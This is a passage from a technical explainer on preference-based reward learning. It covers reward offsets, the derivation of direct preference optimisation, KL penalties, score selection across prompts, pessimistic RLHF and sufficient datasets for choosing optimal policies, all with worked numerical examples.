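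The offset also doesn't change which policy is optimal, because the model doesn't choose the prompt. Adding c(x) to the reward changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average of c over the prompts that users send.

The second step of the two-step example gives a case with two prompts, L and R, and two possible answers to each, c and d. Suppose users send each prompt with equal probability and the rewards are (1, 3, 4, 0) as before. Adding 10 to both rewards in L adds 5 to every policy's expected reward, and the best answers are still d in L and c in R. Of the four dimensions, two are offsets and two are differences between answers. When this process appeared earlier with a random starting state, people revealed how the two states compare by comparing trajectories from L with trajectories from R, but nobody makes that comparison here.

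### Direct preference optimisation

Developers rarely maximise the learned reward alone, since a model that strays far from its original behaviour may produce answers on which the reward model is wrong. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The objective is the average, over prompts and the policy's answers, of

r(x,y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

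The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. In this section, β is the weight of this penalty.

The best policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

and the sum runs over all answers. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so it cancels and π* stays the same.

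The formula is hard to use directly, because nobody can sum over all possible answers to compute Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid the sum by using the fact that offsets don't matter. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it is an offset and cancels when people compare two answers. With σ for the logistic function, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

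P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[ π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] ).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts it until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

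Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that π_ref gives every answer a positive probability. DPO can therefore represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. In each class, the reward of this form is the one whose partition function Z(x) equals 1 at every prompt.

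The table shows this reward for the two-prompt example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses c and d equally often. The reward equals r − 2.43 in L and r − 3.33 in R. The last two columns give the best policy's probabilities for the original reward and for twice that reward.

| Prompt and answer | Reward r | DPO reward | Probability under r | Probability under 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
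| L, c | 1 | −1.43 | 12% | 2% |
| L, d | 3 | 0.57 | 88% | 98% |
| R, c | 4 | 0.67 | 98% | 99.97% |
| R, d | 0 | −3.33 | 2% | 0.03% |

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses the log-policy reward from inverse reinforcement learning, which depends on a similar convention. In DPO, the convention alone sets the reward's level at each prompt. The best answers in L and R have DPO rewards of 0.57 and 0.67, although their true rewards are 3 and 4.

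Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with a separate reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, the best setting for PPO.

An offset can still slow reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it can give the policy gradient, the estimated direction of improvement, a high variance. Suppose a model in L chooses c and d equally often and learns from one sampled answer at a time. The gradient estimate for the log-odds of d is half the reward if the model samples d and minus half the reward if it samples c. With rewards of 1 for c and 3 for d, the estimates are −0.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.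 Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the mean at 0.5 but raises the standard deviation to 51. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt makes both estimates exactly 0.5. Developers often subtract an estimate of this average, such as the score of a human-written answer.

### Scale under the KL penalty

Without a penalty, multiplying r by a positive number leaves the best answers unchanged. With a penalty, the best policy depends on r/β, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. In the example, doubling the reward raises the probability of d in L from 88% to 98%. With β = 10, the probability of d is only 55%, because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is large relative to the reward difference of 2.

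Under the logistic link, comparisons determine the reward only relative to the temperature of people's choices. If the true temperature is 2 but the learner assumes 1, it recovers half of every reward difference, and with β = 1 its policy chooses d in L only 73% of the time. When people choose more randomly, the learned policy is closer to the reference, even if they value the answers the same.

If the scale is wrong by the same factor on every prompt, a developer can compensate by changing β. This doesn't work if people are noisier on some prompts than on others, because each prompt would need a different β. If everyone always prefers d to c, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted difference grows, so DPO pushes the probability of d towards 100% whatever the value of β.

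### Scores compared across prompts

Prompt offsets matter when someone uses the scores to compare answers to different prompts. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of the four answers in the example as training data. The two with the highest true rewards are d in L and c in R. If the reward model's offset adds 5 in L, the scores become (6, 8, 4, 0), and the developer keeps both answers to L and discards c in R, the best of the four. Keeping every answer that scores above a threshold of 2 also fails, because it admits c in L, whose true reward is 1.

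Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters for real reward models. They took 378 prompts with four answers each from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 answers. The 30% that each model scored highest had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would give 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

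They then had two language models write 12 further answers to each prompt and subtracted the average score of those answers from the scores for that prompt. This changes only the offset, so every ranking within a prompt stays the same. But the subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers, and the average rating of the selection fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 for the six models. The original offsets therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better answers.

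This is surprising for the three models that had learned only from pairs, because their training loss doesn't constrain the offsets. One of them had the largest drop, 0.33. A likely explanation is that a neural network scores all prompts with the same weights, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt affects its scores for others. The offset is unidentified in that the data allow any value, but training doesn't pick a value at random, nor is it guaranteed to pick a good one.

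To test whether better offsets help, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models that differed only in their offsets. They split the usual squared error on ratings into the error in the differences within a prompt and the error in the prompt's average. One version learned from both parts, a second had the averages shuffled between prompts, and a third ignored the averages. They trained five models of each version on 5,239 prompts and tested them on 1,123 others.

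At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 higher than those selected by the version without averages, and 0.111 higher than those selected by the version with shuffled averages. But the version without averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately than the version with correct ones (76.1% against 75.3%). A benchmark that compares answers only within prompts would therefore have given a higher score to the model that was worse at selecting data. The results at 0.6 billion parameters were similar. In a preliminary test, however, models fine-tuned on data selected with the original scores did no better than those fine-tuned on data selected after the subtraction.

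Score thresholds transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. *InfAlign* (2024) found a related problem by comparing the scores and ranks of 100 answers to each of ten prompts. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score can belong to a typical answer to one prompt and an unusually good answer to another.

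People can supply the missing information by comparing answers to different prompts. In the example, they would prefer d in L to c in R 27% of the time, which implies a reward difference of −1. Repeating one such comparison often enough determines the difference between the two prompts' offsets. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that this assumes people judge all answers on a single scale. A rater may have no clear sense of whether a good poem is better than a correct proof.

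Another option is to ask about answers one at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the value of each answer as normally distributed, with an unknown mean and standard deviation. Preferences alone leave both a shift and a common scale undetermined. The paper proves that knowing how often the value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds determines the mean and standard deviation. For example, if an answer's value exceeds 0 with probability 93.3% and 2 with probability 69.1%, then 0 lies 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and 2 lies 0.5 below it, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 3. This also fixes the prompt offsets, as long as the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt.

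### Averaged and combined reward models

Developers sometimes combine several reward models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. Averaging their scores keeps the offsets harmless, because the average of several offsets is an offset. With other combinations, the offsets are not harmless.

Suppose one model gives c and d in L scores of 1 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 2. The averages are 2 and 2.5, which favour d. A cautious developer might instead use the lower of the two scores for each answer, which gives 1 for c and 2 for d and also favours d. Now subtract 5 from both of the second model's scores, which changes neither its ranking nor its fit to the comparisons. The averages still favour d, but the second model now supplies the lower score for both answers, −2 for c and −3 for d, which favours c. The developer could remove each model's offset before taking the minimum by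 subtracting the model's score for a common reference answer from its other scores.

An average of several reward models' scores still depends on each model's scale. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured occupational bias as a difference between scores, which averaged 26.975 for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for another. According to the paper, raw score differences are not comparable across models because each model's scale is arbitrary. If a developer averaged the raw scores of two models whose scales differed this much, the model with the larger scale would determine almost every comparison.

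### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's answer influences what the user writes next, so the model has some control over later prompts. The full two-step example can represent this, with s0 as the first prompt, where the answers a and b lead to the prompts L and R, and the model then answers c or d.

Suppose people compare answers only within each prompt and judge each answer by its own reward. Adding 2 to both rewards in R then changes none of their choices, so the offset in R is still unidentified. But the offset now affects the optimal policy, because adding 2 raises the return of b-c from 4 to 6, above the 5 of a-d, and changes the best first answer from a to b.

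An offset in R is harmless only if the reward for b, which leads to R, is reduced by the same amount, which is potential shaping again. People can detect an offset that lacks this reduction if they compare whole conversations instead of single answers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces Cao and colleagues' result about expert behaviour to a 2002 proof by Magnac and Thesmar.

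The log Z terms that cancel in DPO don't cancel over several turns if the two conversations pass through different prompts. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, log Z is 2.43 in L and 3.33 in R. If we apply DPO's formula to each turn as a separate problem and drop these terms, the predicted advantage of a-d over b-c is 1.89 instead of 1. *TGDPO* (2025) derives the same kind of uncancelled term when it assigns rewards to individual tokens, the word fragments that make up an answer. After two answers diverge, their tokens follow different text and so have different values of Z.

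The terms do cancel if the policy plans ahead and the user's replies are predictable. Under the best policy for the whole conversation, the value of answer a is its reward plus log Z(L). Solving for the reward gives a −log Z(L) term that cancels the +log Z(L) from the next turn. In the example, the log ratios for a and d sum to 0.97 and those for b and c to −0.03, which gives the correct difference of 1. If the user's reply is random, the first turn contains the average of log Z over possible next prompts, while the second contains log Z for the prompt that occurred, so part of the term remains.

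### Coverage in linear reward models

The earlier results concern data without limit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study how much return a policy loses when the number of comparisons, n, is finite. They assume that the reward is linear,

r(x,y) = θ · φ(x,y),

where φ(x,y) is a known list of d features and θ is a list of unknown weights. The features might come from a language model with its last layer removed. The policy simply chooses the answer with the highest reward, without a KL penalty.

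To make θ identifiable, the paper requires the entries of θ to sum to zero and limits its length to B. With a single prompt and a separate feature for each answer, the sum constraint removes the one free constant. In the two-prompt example with a separate feature for each of the four rewards, it removes only the shift common to both prompts and leaves the direction (1, 1, −1, −1) free.

This does no harm, because they measure error in a way that ignores the free directions. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference between the features of the two compared answers. Apart from the regularising term and the division by n, this is the matrix M from Dueling Posterior Sampling, with features in place of visit counts. The size of an error e in the weights is

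‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣe),

which is the root mean square error in the predicted reward differences over the compared pairs. An error of (10, 10, 0, 0) in the two-prompt example has size zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate has an error of at most the order of

(1/γ) √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed reward differences. It is small when some answers are so much better than others that people's choices between them are nearly certain. The proof adds λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to Σ so that the sum is always invertible.

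A small error in this norm doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the best answers may differ from the others in ways the comparisons rarely covered. Zhu and colleagues show this with four answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every answer and is included only so that the weights sum to zero. People compare y₁ with y₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, which reveals the second weight. The remaining comparison, of y₂ with y₃, is the only evidence about the first weight.

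In that comparison, people prefer y₃ 73% of the time and y₂ 27% of the time. When they prefer y₂, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the policy typically chooses y₁ or y₂ and loses at least 1. More comparisons of y₁ with y₂ don't help. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although the error in the covariance norm shrinks to zero. Even an error of 2 in the first weight adds only 4/n to the squared norm.

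Zhu and colleagues address this with a pessimistic algorithm. It considers every weight vector within the error bound of the estimate, finds the lowest expected reward that any of these vectors gives each policy, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. With high probability, the true weights are among these vectors, so the lowest value for y₁ can't exceed its true reward of −0.9. The value of y₄ depends only on the second weight, which the comparisons cover well, so its lowest value rises towards 0.1 as n grows. The algorithm then avoids y₁ and y₂ even if the single comparison was misleading.

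In general, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most on the order of the estimation error multiplied by a coverage term,

‖ (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) ( E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v ) ‖,

where π* is now the policy that maximises the true reward. The term is large if the best policy's average features point in a direction that the comparisons seldom covered. In the four-answer example, with v = 0, it is close to 1. The guarantee requires coverage of the best policy only, so poor data on bad answers do not spoil it.

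The learner may choose any fixed vector v, because subtracting v changes every policy's value by the same amount, but a bad choice can make the bound useless. Suppose two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight, and with v = 0 the coverage term grows without limit as λ shrinks. But that weight doesn't affect which answer is better, because both answers have the same first feature. Setting v = (1, 0) removes that feature and keeps the term at or below 1. With many prompts, setting v to the average features of a reference policy removes all the prompt offsets, because only differences between answers to the same prompt remain.

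Zhu and colleagues simulated the four-answer example 100 times for each of several values of n from 10 to 500. The maximum likelihood estimate converged in the covariance norm but did not lead to a good policy, while the loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero. For reward models that are nonlinear in their weights, their error bound contains a term that does not vanish as n grows.

They suggest that the KL penalty works partly because it approximates pessimism by keeping the model close to answers that the data cover. The approximation is best when the reference policy generated the answers that people compared. The penalty depends on how unlikely an answer is under the reference policy, while pessimism depends on how few comparisons help estimate its reward. If a different model generated the compared answers, an answer can be likely under the reference policy and still have a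 poorly known reward.

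## Finding the directions that can change the decision, from 2021 to 2026

A learner often knows something about the reward before it asks any questions. If it knows that certain policies cannot be the best, it doesn't need to learn exactly how bad they are, so some directions in the relevant subspace no longer affect the decision. In the two-step example, three of the six reward dimensions are relevant. A learner that knows d is better than c in L, and c is better than d in R, needs only one of the three, because the only remaining choice is between the policies a-d and b-c.

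### Questions that separate candidate policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to choose which questions to ask. In its example, a robot collects food for a person on a small grid and has time for only four moves. The robot can ask the person to rate any of the four foods. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward equally well would ask about all four.

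The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and a set of candidate policies. It builds this set by posterior sampling, computing an approximately optimal policy for each reward it draws. It then chooses each question in two steps:

1. Find the two candidates π₁ and π₂ for which the difference in expected return, J(π₁) − J(π₂), has the highest entropy.
2. Ask the question with the largest expected information gain about that difference.

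If the learner's beliefs are Gaussian and each answer is a linear measurement of the reward with Gaussian noise, both steps reduce to calculating variances. The learner picks the pair of policies whose difference in expected return has the largest variance, then asks the question that would leave the least variance in that difference.

Suppose the candidates in the two-step example are a-d and b-c, and the learner's beliefs about the six rewards are independent, each with variance 1. The difference between the two returns depends on four rewards, so its variance is 4. The table shows how much of that variance remains after one answer with noise variance 1.

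| Question | Variance left in J(a-d) − J(b-c) | Total variance left in the six rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| Reward for (L,c) | 4 | 5.5 |
| a-c against a-d | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| Reward for (s0,a) | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| a-d against b-c | 0.8 | 5.2 |

A learner that minimised total variance would give queries about (L,c) and (s0,a) equal priority, although neither candidate ever visits (L,c). Comparing the two candidates directly is best by both measures, but its advantage is much larger in the first column.

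In Dueling Posterior Sampling, the question is always a comparison between trajectories from the two sampled policies. Lindner and colleagues choose the policies and the question separately, so the expert can rate a single state if that is more informative or the only kind of question available.

Lindner and colleagues considered having the learner ask whichever question would reveal the most about which policy is optimal, but saw two problems. Tracking a distribution over all policies is generally intractable, and the learner might waste questions on telling apart policies with nearly equal returns. They reported that their method performed similarly to or better than earlier methods with significantly fewer questions in simulated environments, including a driving task and continuous robot control.

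The method selects a good next question, but it doesn't establish how many questions a task requires. Its success also depends on the candidate policies. If none of them is optimal, the learner can resolve every difference between them and still choose a bad policy.

### Sufficient datasets for linear programmes

In *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025) work out exactly which data are enough to find an optimal decision in one broad class of problems, linear programmes with a bounded set of feasible solutions. The task is to find the vector x that minimises a cost c · x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The decision-maker knows A and b, but knows only that the cost vector c lies in some set C. They must choose a dataset of queries q₁, …, q_N in advance, and each query qᵢ reveals the number c · qᵢ exactly.

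A dataset is sufficient if its readings, together with the knowledge that c lies in C, determine the whole set of optimal solutions for every c in C. Equivalently, any two cost vectors in C that give the same readings must have the same optimal solutions. Skalse and colleagues used the same test for harmless ambiguity, but here it applies only to rewards that the learner considers possible. This criterion is also narrower than Blackwell's 1953 theory, which ranks one source of data above another only if the first is at least as useful for every possible decision.

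Bennouna and colleagues apply their results to hiring. The results also apply to policies when x is the visit counts and c = −r. The flow equations Mx = μ then replace Ax = b, and choosing a policy becomes a linear programme. Noisy comparisons with a known logistic link reveal the difference in return, which is a linear measurement of r. The consequences for policies, including all the figures for the two-step example, come from this substitution and do not appear in their paper.

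Proposition 4 covers the case with no prior knowledge, where c could be any vector. Let Ker A be the null space of the constraints, which contains every vector δ with Aδ = 0. Let F₀ contain the vectors that are zero in every variable that no feasible solution can use. A dataset is then sufficient if and only if

F₀ ∩ Ker A ⊂ span(q₁, …, q_N).

The left side is the span of all differences between feasible solutions. A change to the cost that is orthogonal to these differences adds the same amount to the cost of every feasible solution, so, like an irrelevant dimension, it cannot change which solution is optimal.

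For policies, the relevant subspace is the intersection of Ker A, the null space of the flow equations, and F₀, which excludes state-action pairs that the agent cannot reach. Without prior knowledge, exact readings therefore determine the optimal policies if and only if they span this subspace. Spanning it takes 30 independent readings in the earlier process with 10 reachable states and 4 actions, and 3 in the two-step example.

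If the readings leave out even one of these directions, the learner can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose again that it never compares a trajectory through L with one through R. Whatever rule it uses to choose the first action, some reward gives the same readings but makes the other action better by 1,000, or by any other amount. Proposition 4 includes this result for linear programmes in general. Prior knowledge matters because even a rough limit on the rewards rules out some of these extreme cases.

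### Directions that matter within a set of possible costs

A linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set. Bennouna and colleagues assign each corner x* its optimality cone, the set of cost vectors for which x* is optimal. Ng and Russell's set of rewards that explain an expert's policy is the same kind of cone. The cones cover all possible cost vectors. Two neighbouring cones share a boundary, and for cost vectors on that boundary, both corresponding corners are optimal.

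To solve the programme, the decision-maker only has to find out which cone contains c. If C lies inside a single cone, the decision-maker needs no data. If C crosses the boundary between two neighbouring cones, the decision-maker has to learn which side c is on, which depends on the sign of c · δ, where δ is the edge from one corner to the other.

An edge is a relevant extreme direction if some cost vector in C makes both of its ends optimal. Suppose C is open, meaning that any small enough change to a member stays in C, and convex, meaning that C contains the line segment between any two members. Then, by Theorem 1, a dataset is sufficient if and only if its span contains every relevant extreme direction.

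The feasible set in the two-step example is a tetrahedron with the four trajectories as its corners, so each pair of trajectories forms an edge. Now let the prior knowledge be that d is better than c in L and c is better than d in R. The edge from a-c to a-d is no longer relevant, because these trajectories never tie under the rewards that remain. A tie for best between a-d and b-d is impossible too, since b-c would beat both. Only a-d and b-c can tie for best, and the edge between them is

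(1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0).

The six reward numbers therefore reduce to three relevant directions, and then to one. One comparison, a-d against b-c, determines r · (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0), which is 1 for the true reward. The learner chooses a-d without learning how much better d is than c in L, or c than d in R. If it had known only that d is better in L, b-d could also have been best, and two directions would have remained.

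Both directions of Theorem 1 have short proofs. For the first, suppose the queries in the dataset don't span some relevant edge δ. Some cost vector in C makes both ends of δ optimal, and the cost can be changed in a way that breaks this tie without changing any query's reading. Because C is open, a small enough change of this kind keeps the cost vector in C. The decision-maker then sees identical readings for two cost vectors with different optimal solutions.

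For instance, the reward (1, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0) gives a-d and b-c the same return of 4. Adding 0.1 to the reward for (s0,b) makes b-c the best trajectory, and subtracting 0.1 makes a-d the best. Neither change affects the results of comparisons within L or within R.

If the dataset isn't sufficient, two cost vectors c and c′ in C give the same readings, but some corner x is optimal for c and not for c′. The line segment from c to c′ stays in C because C is convex. At the last point on the segment where x is still optimal, x ties with a neighbouring corner along some edge δ, and beyond that point the neighbour has a lower cost. So δ is relevant and (c′ − c) · δ is not zero. But because the readings are the same, c′ − c is orthogonal to every query, so the queries cannot span δ.

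### From ties to reachable solutions

Listing all the edges along which ties can occur is difficult in a large problem, but Theorem 2 makes this unnecessary. A solution is reachable if it is optimal for at least one cost vector in C. For any convex C, the relevant extreme directions have the same span as the differences between reachable solutions.

The proof again uses a straight line between two cost vectors in C. Along this line, the optimal corner changes only at points where the old and new corners are both optimal. Edges connect all the optimal corners at such a point, and each of these edges is relevant. The difference between any two reachable corners is therefore a sum of relevant edges.

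In a decision process, the learner therefore needs to learn the reward only along the directions spanned by differences in visit counts between policies that might still be optimal. If k distinct corners of the set of achievable visit counts might still be optimal, at most k − 1 directions matter, however large the process is. In the process with 10 states and 4 actions, five such corners would leave at most four directions to learn, compared with 30 at the start.

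Suppose the learner in the two-step example estimates the rewards as (2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0) and knows that each true reward differs from its estimate by less than w. The table shows how many exact readings the learner needs if it can compare trajectories, and how many it needs if it can only query the reward of one state-action pair at a time.

| w | Possible best trajectories | Comparisons needed | Single rewards needed |
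|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | a-d | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.25, up to 1 | a-d, b-c | 1 | 4 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | a-d, b-c, a-c | 2 | 5 |
| Above 2 | All four | 3 | 6 |

Comparisons do so well here because each one directly measures a difference between two trajectories. To find the same difference from single rewards, the learner has to ask about every state-action pair on which the trajectories differ.

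### Computing the directions

To find these directions, Bennouna and colleagues pick any cost vector in C and start with an optimal solution x₀ for it. They search C for another cost vector with an optimal solution x* such that x* − x₀ is linearly independent of the directions already found. They add x* − x₀ to the list and repeat until the search fails. Each successful search adds one dimension, so the number of these searches equals the number of independent directions that matter.

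The search uses two techniques. The first removes the part of x* − x₀ that the current list already spans, then takes the inner product of the remainder with a random Gaussian vector. If the remainder is nonzero, the inner product is almost certainly nonzero too, so minimising and maximising this one linear quantity is enough.

The second device turns "x is optimal for c" into explicit constraints. A feasible x is optimal if there are vectors λ and g ≥ 0 with

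Aᵀλ + g = c and xᵢgᵢ = 0 for every i.

In a decision process, −λ gives a value for each state, and g gives the loss from each action. For the true reward in the two-step example, the values can be 5, 3 and 4, and g is then (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 4), which lists the regrets of the six actions. The condition xᵢgᵢ = 0 means that the policy never takes an action that loses return. A 0-1 variable for each i can replace this product by recording which factor may be non-zero. If linear inequalities define C, each search is then a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good software exists.

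With the same prior knowledge about L and R, the algorithm starts from the true reward and finds that a-d is optimal. It then finds a reward under which b-c is optimal and adds the direction (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0) or its negative. No reward in the set makes a-c or b-d optimal, so the next search fails and the algorithm stops.

If each query can reveal only one entry of c and C is open, the smallest sufficient dataset contains each entry that is non-zero in at least one of the directions found. The decision-maker queries these entries, chooses a cost vector in C that fits the results, and solves the programme for that vector. The fitted vector may differ from the true one, but the differences do not affect the solution.

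### Interviews and subway routes

Bennouna and colleagues tested the method on a hiring problem in which an employer will hire 20 of 100 candidates and must decide in advance whom to interview. An interview reveals a candidate's value exactly. The employer already knows each candidate's grade average, between 2 and 4, and years of experience, from 1 to 5. A candidate's value is a weighted sum of these two numbers plus an error. The employer knows only that both weights are between 4 and 5 and that the error is within a given limit.

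They ran the algorithm on simulated candidates for four sizes of error. They then repeated the runs with an added limit of eight hires from each of the groups with one, two, three and four years of experience.

| Size of error | Interviews, no group limits | Interviews, with group limits |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 24 | 28 |
| Third | 31 | 43 |
| Largest | 52 | 70 |

Without group limits, the algorithm selects the middle candidates for interviews. It skips the strongest, whom the employer will hire in any case, and the weakest, whom it will never hire. Group limits leave fewer possible hiring plans, but the employer needs more interviews. A smaller set of options can require more information because the number of interviews depends on which plans might be best, and the limits bring more candidates into contention.

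In *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) add an application that is closer to a decision process. A city wants to build the cheapest subway line between two points and must choose which street segments to survey. They used the street map of a real US neighbourhood, took each segment's length as its estimated cost, and let the true costs differ from the estimates by up to 7%, 30% or 99%.

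With an error of up to 7%, the segments to survey form a loop made up of the best estimated route and one alternative. With an error of up to 99%, the algorithm selects almost every segment, omitting those that no route can use and those that every route must use. A segment on every route adds the same amount to every option, like a bonus for every first step in the two-step example. The direction (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0) is also a loop of this kind, with a-d on one side and b-c on the other.

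### Exact prior knowledge, 2026

The 2025 theorem requires an open set of costs, so it doesn't apply when the learner knows exact equations between rewards. Suppose, contrary to the true reward in the two-step example, that c and d have equal rewards in L and also in R, and that the learner knows this. Changing one reward slightly breaks an equation, so the set isn't open. All four trajectories can still be optimal, and their differences span three dimensions. But the learner already knows that the two trajectories through L have equal reward, as do the two through R, so it needs only one comparison between a trajectory through L and one through R. Comparisons that span all three dimensions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

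The 2026 extension covers sets that are relatively open, meaning open within the space that the equations define. Let dir(C) be the span of the differences between cost vectors in C. The component of c in any direction orthogonal to dir(C) is the same for every member of C, so the decision-maker already knows it. For a relatively open convex set, a dataset is sufficient if and only if

relevant directions ⊂ dir(C)^⊥ + span(q₁, …, q_N).

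The left side is what the decision-maker needs to know. On the right, dir(C)^⊥ is what prior knowledge supplies, and the span is what the queries measure. Bennouna and colleagues define the missing information as the dimension of the relevant directions minus the dimension of the part that prior knowledge supplies. With equal rewards in each state of the example, this is 3 − 2 = 1. A sufficient dataset needs at least this many queries.

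The decision-maker can achieve this minimum if every vector in some large enough subspace is a possible query. If queries can reveal only the total cost of complete solutions at the corners, the paper's algorithm finds a sufficient set with one more query than the minimum. For example, the learner choosing between a-d and b-c would have to ask for both returns, whereas one comparison would give the difference. Finding the smallest sufficient subset of an arbitrary finite list of queries is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. A developer who wants to select the fewest comparisons from an existing archive faces a problem of this kind.

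### Conditions on the data and the prior knowledge

These counts assume exact readings of differences in return, whereas a noiseless preference gives only the sign of a difference. If the learner reads the exact differences between a-c and the other three trajectories, it gets 2 for a-d, 1 for b-c and −3 for b-d, so a-d is best. If it learns only which trajectory people prefer in each of those pairs, it finds that a-d and b-c both beat a-c, but not which of them is better. One more preference, between a-d and b-c, would settle that. Without prior knowledge, a learner that has to choose all its questions in advance needs all six pairs, because any pair it leaves out might contain the two best trajectories.

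With a logistic link at a temperature of 1, one answer about a-d and b-c is correct 73% of the time, and the majority of 11 independent answers is correct about 95% of the time. For noisy readings in general, Bennouna and colleagues prove that a sufficient dataset still leads to an optimal solution if the noise is small enough. How small depends on the true cost, which the decision-maker doesn't know. In the example, an error below 1 in the estimated difference doesn't change the decision, but if a-d were ahead by only 0.01, the error would have to be below 0.01.

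A learner that chooses each question after seeing the previous answer may need fewer questions. Suppose each reward is within 1.5 of its estimate, for which the table of limits on w gives two comparisons. If the learner compares a-d with b-c first and finds b-c better by more than 1, it can skip the second comparison, because a-c can beat a-d by at most 1 within these limits and so cannot beat b-c. Lindner and colleagues' method can use earlier answers in this way, unlike a plan fixed in advance.

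The constraints, and therefore the transition dynamics, must also be known. If b begins to slip and leads to L half the time, the direction that separates the two remaining policies changes from (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0) to

(1, −1, 0, ½, −½, 0).

Neither the old comparison nor any other single comparison of trajectories now determines the choice, because the trajectories' visit counts differ by whole numbers. The learner can instead compare a-d with b followed by c in R, and with b followed by d in L. The differences in return are 1 and 2, and their average, 1.5, is the advantage of going left. A sufficient dataset is for one known environment, while Villin and colleagues' learner, which chooses environments for the expert, is for cases where we don't know which environment the agent will act in.

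Whether C is open matters even when the prior knowledge contains no exact equations. If the learner knows only that d is at least as good as c in L, and c at least as good as d in R, ties are possible. Finding every optimal policy then requires detecting those ties, which takes all three directions, while finding one optimal policy still requires only the comparison of a-d with b-c. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the two goals require the same data when C is open and convex, so the difference here arises only because the set includes its boundary.

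If the reward is known to come from a finite list, one measurement can identify it without spanning every direction that affects the decision. Suppose the reward is one of (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), which make a-c, a-d and b-c best, respectively. Measuring the reward for (s0,a) gives 1, 2 or 0, which identifies the vector, although the three trajectories span two directions and the prior knowledge supplies neither. The 2026 paper also states its condition for problems with 0-1 choices and any set of costs, but this list is a counterexample. Spanning the missing directions is always enough, but it is necessary only under conditions such as relative openness.

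Bennouna and colleagues leave approximate solutions, which could require much less data, as an open problem. If each reward is within 0.3 of its estimate, b-c might be better than a-d, so finding the exact optimum takes one comparison. But b-c can be better by at most 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, so a learner that tolerates a loss of 0.2 can choose a-d without any comparisons.

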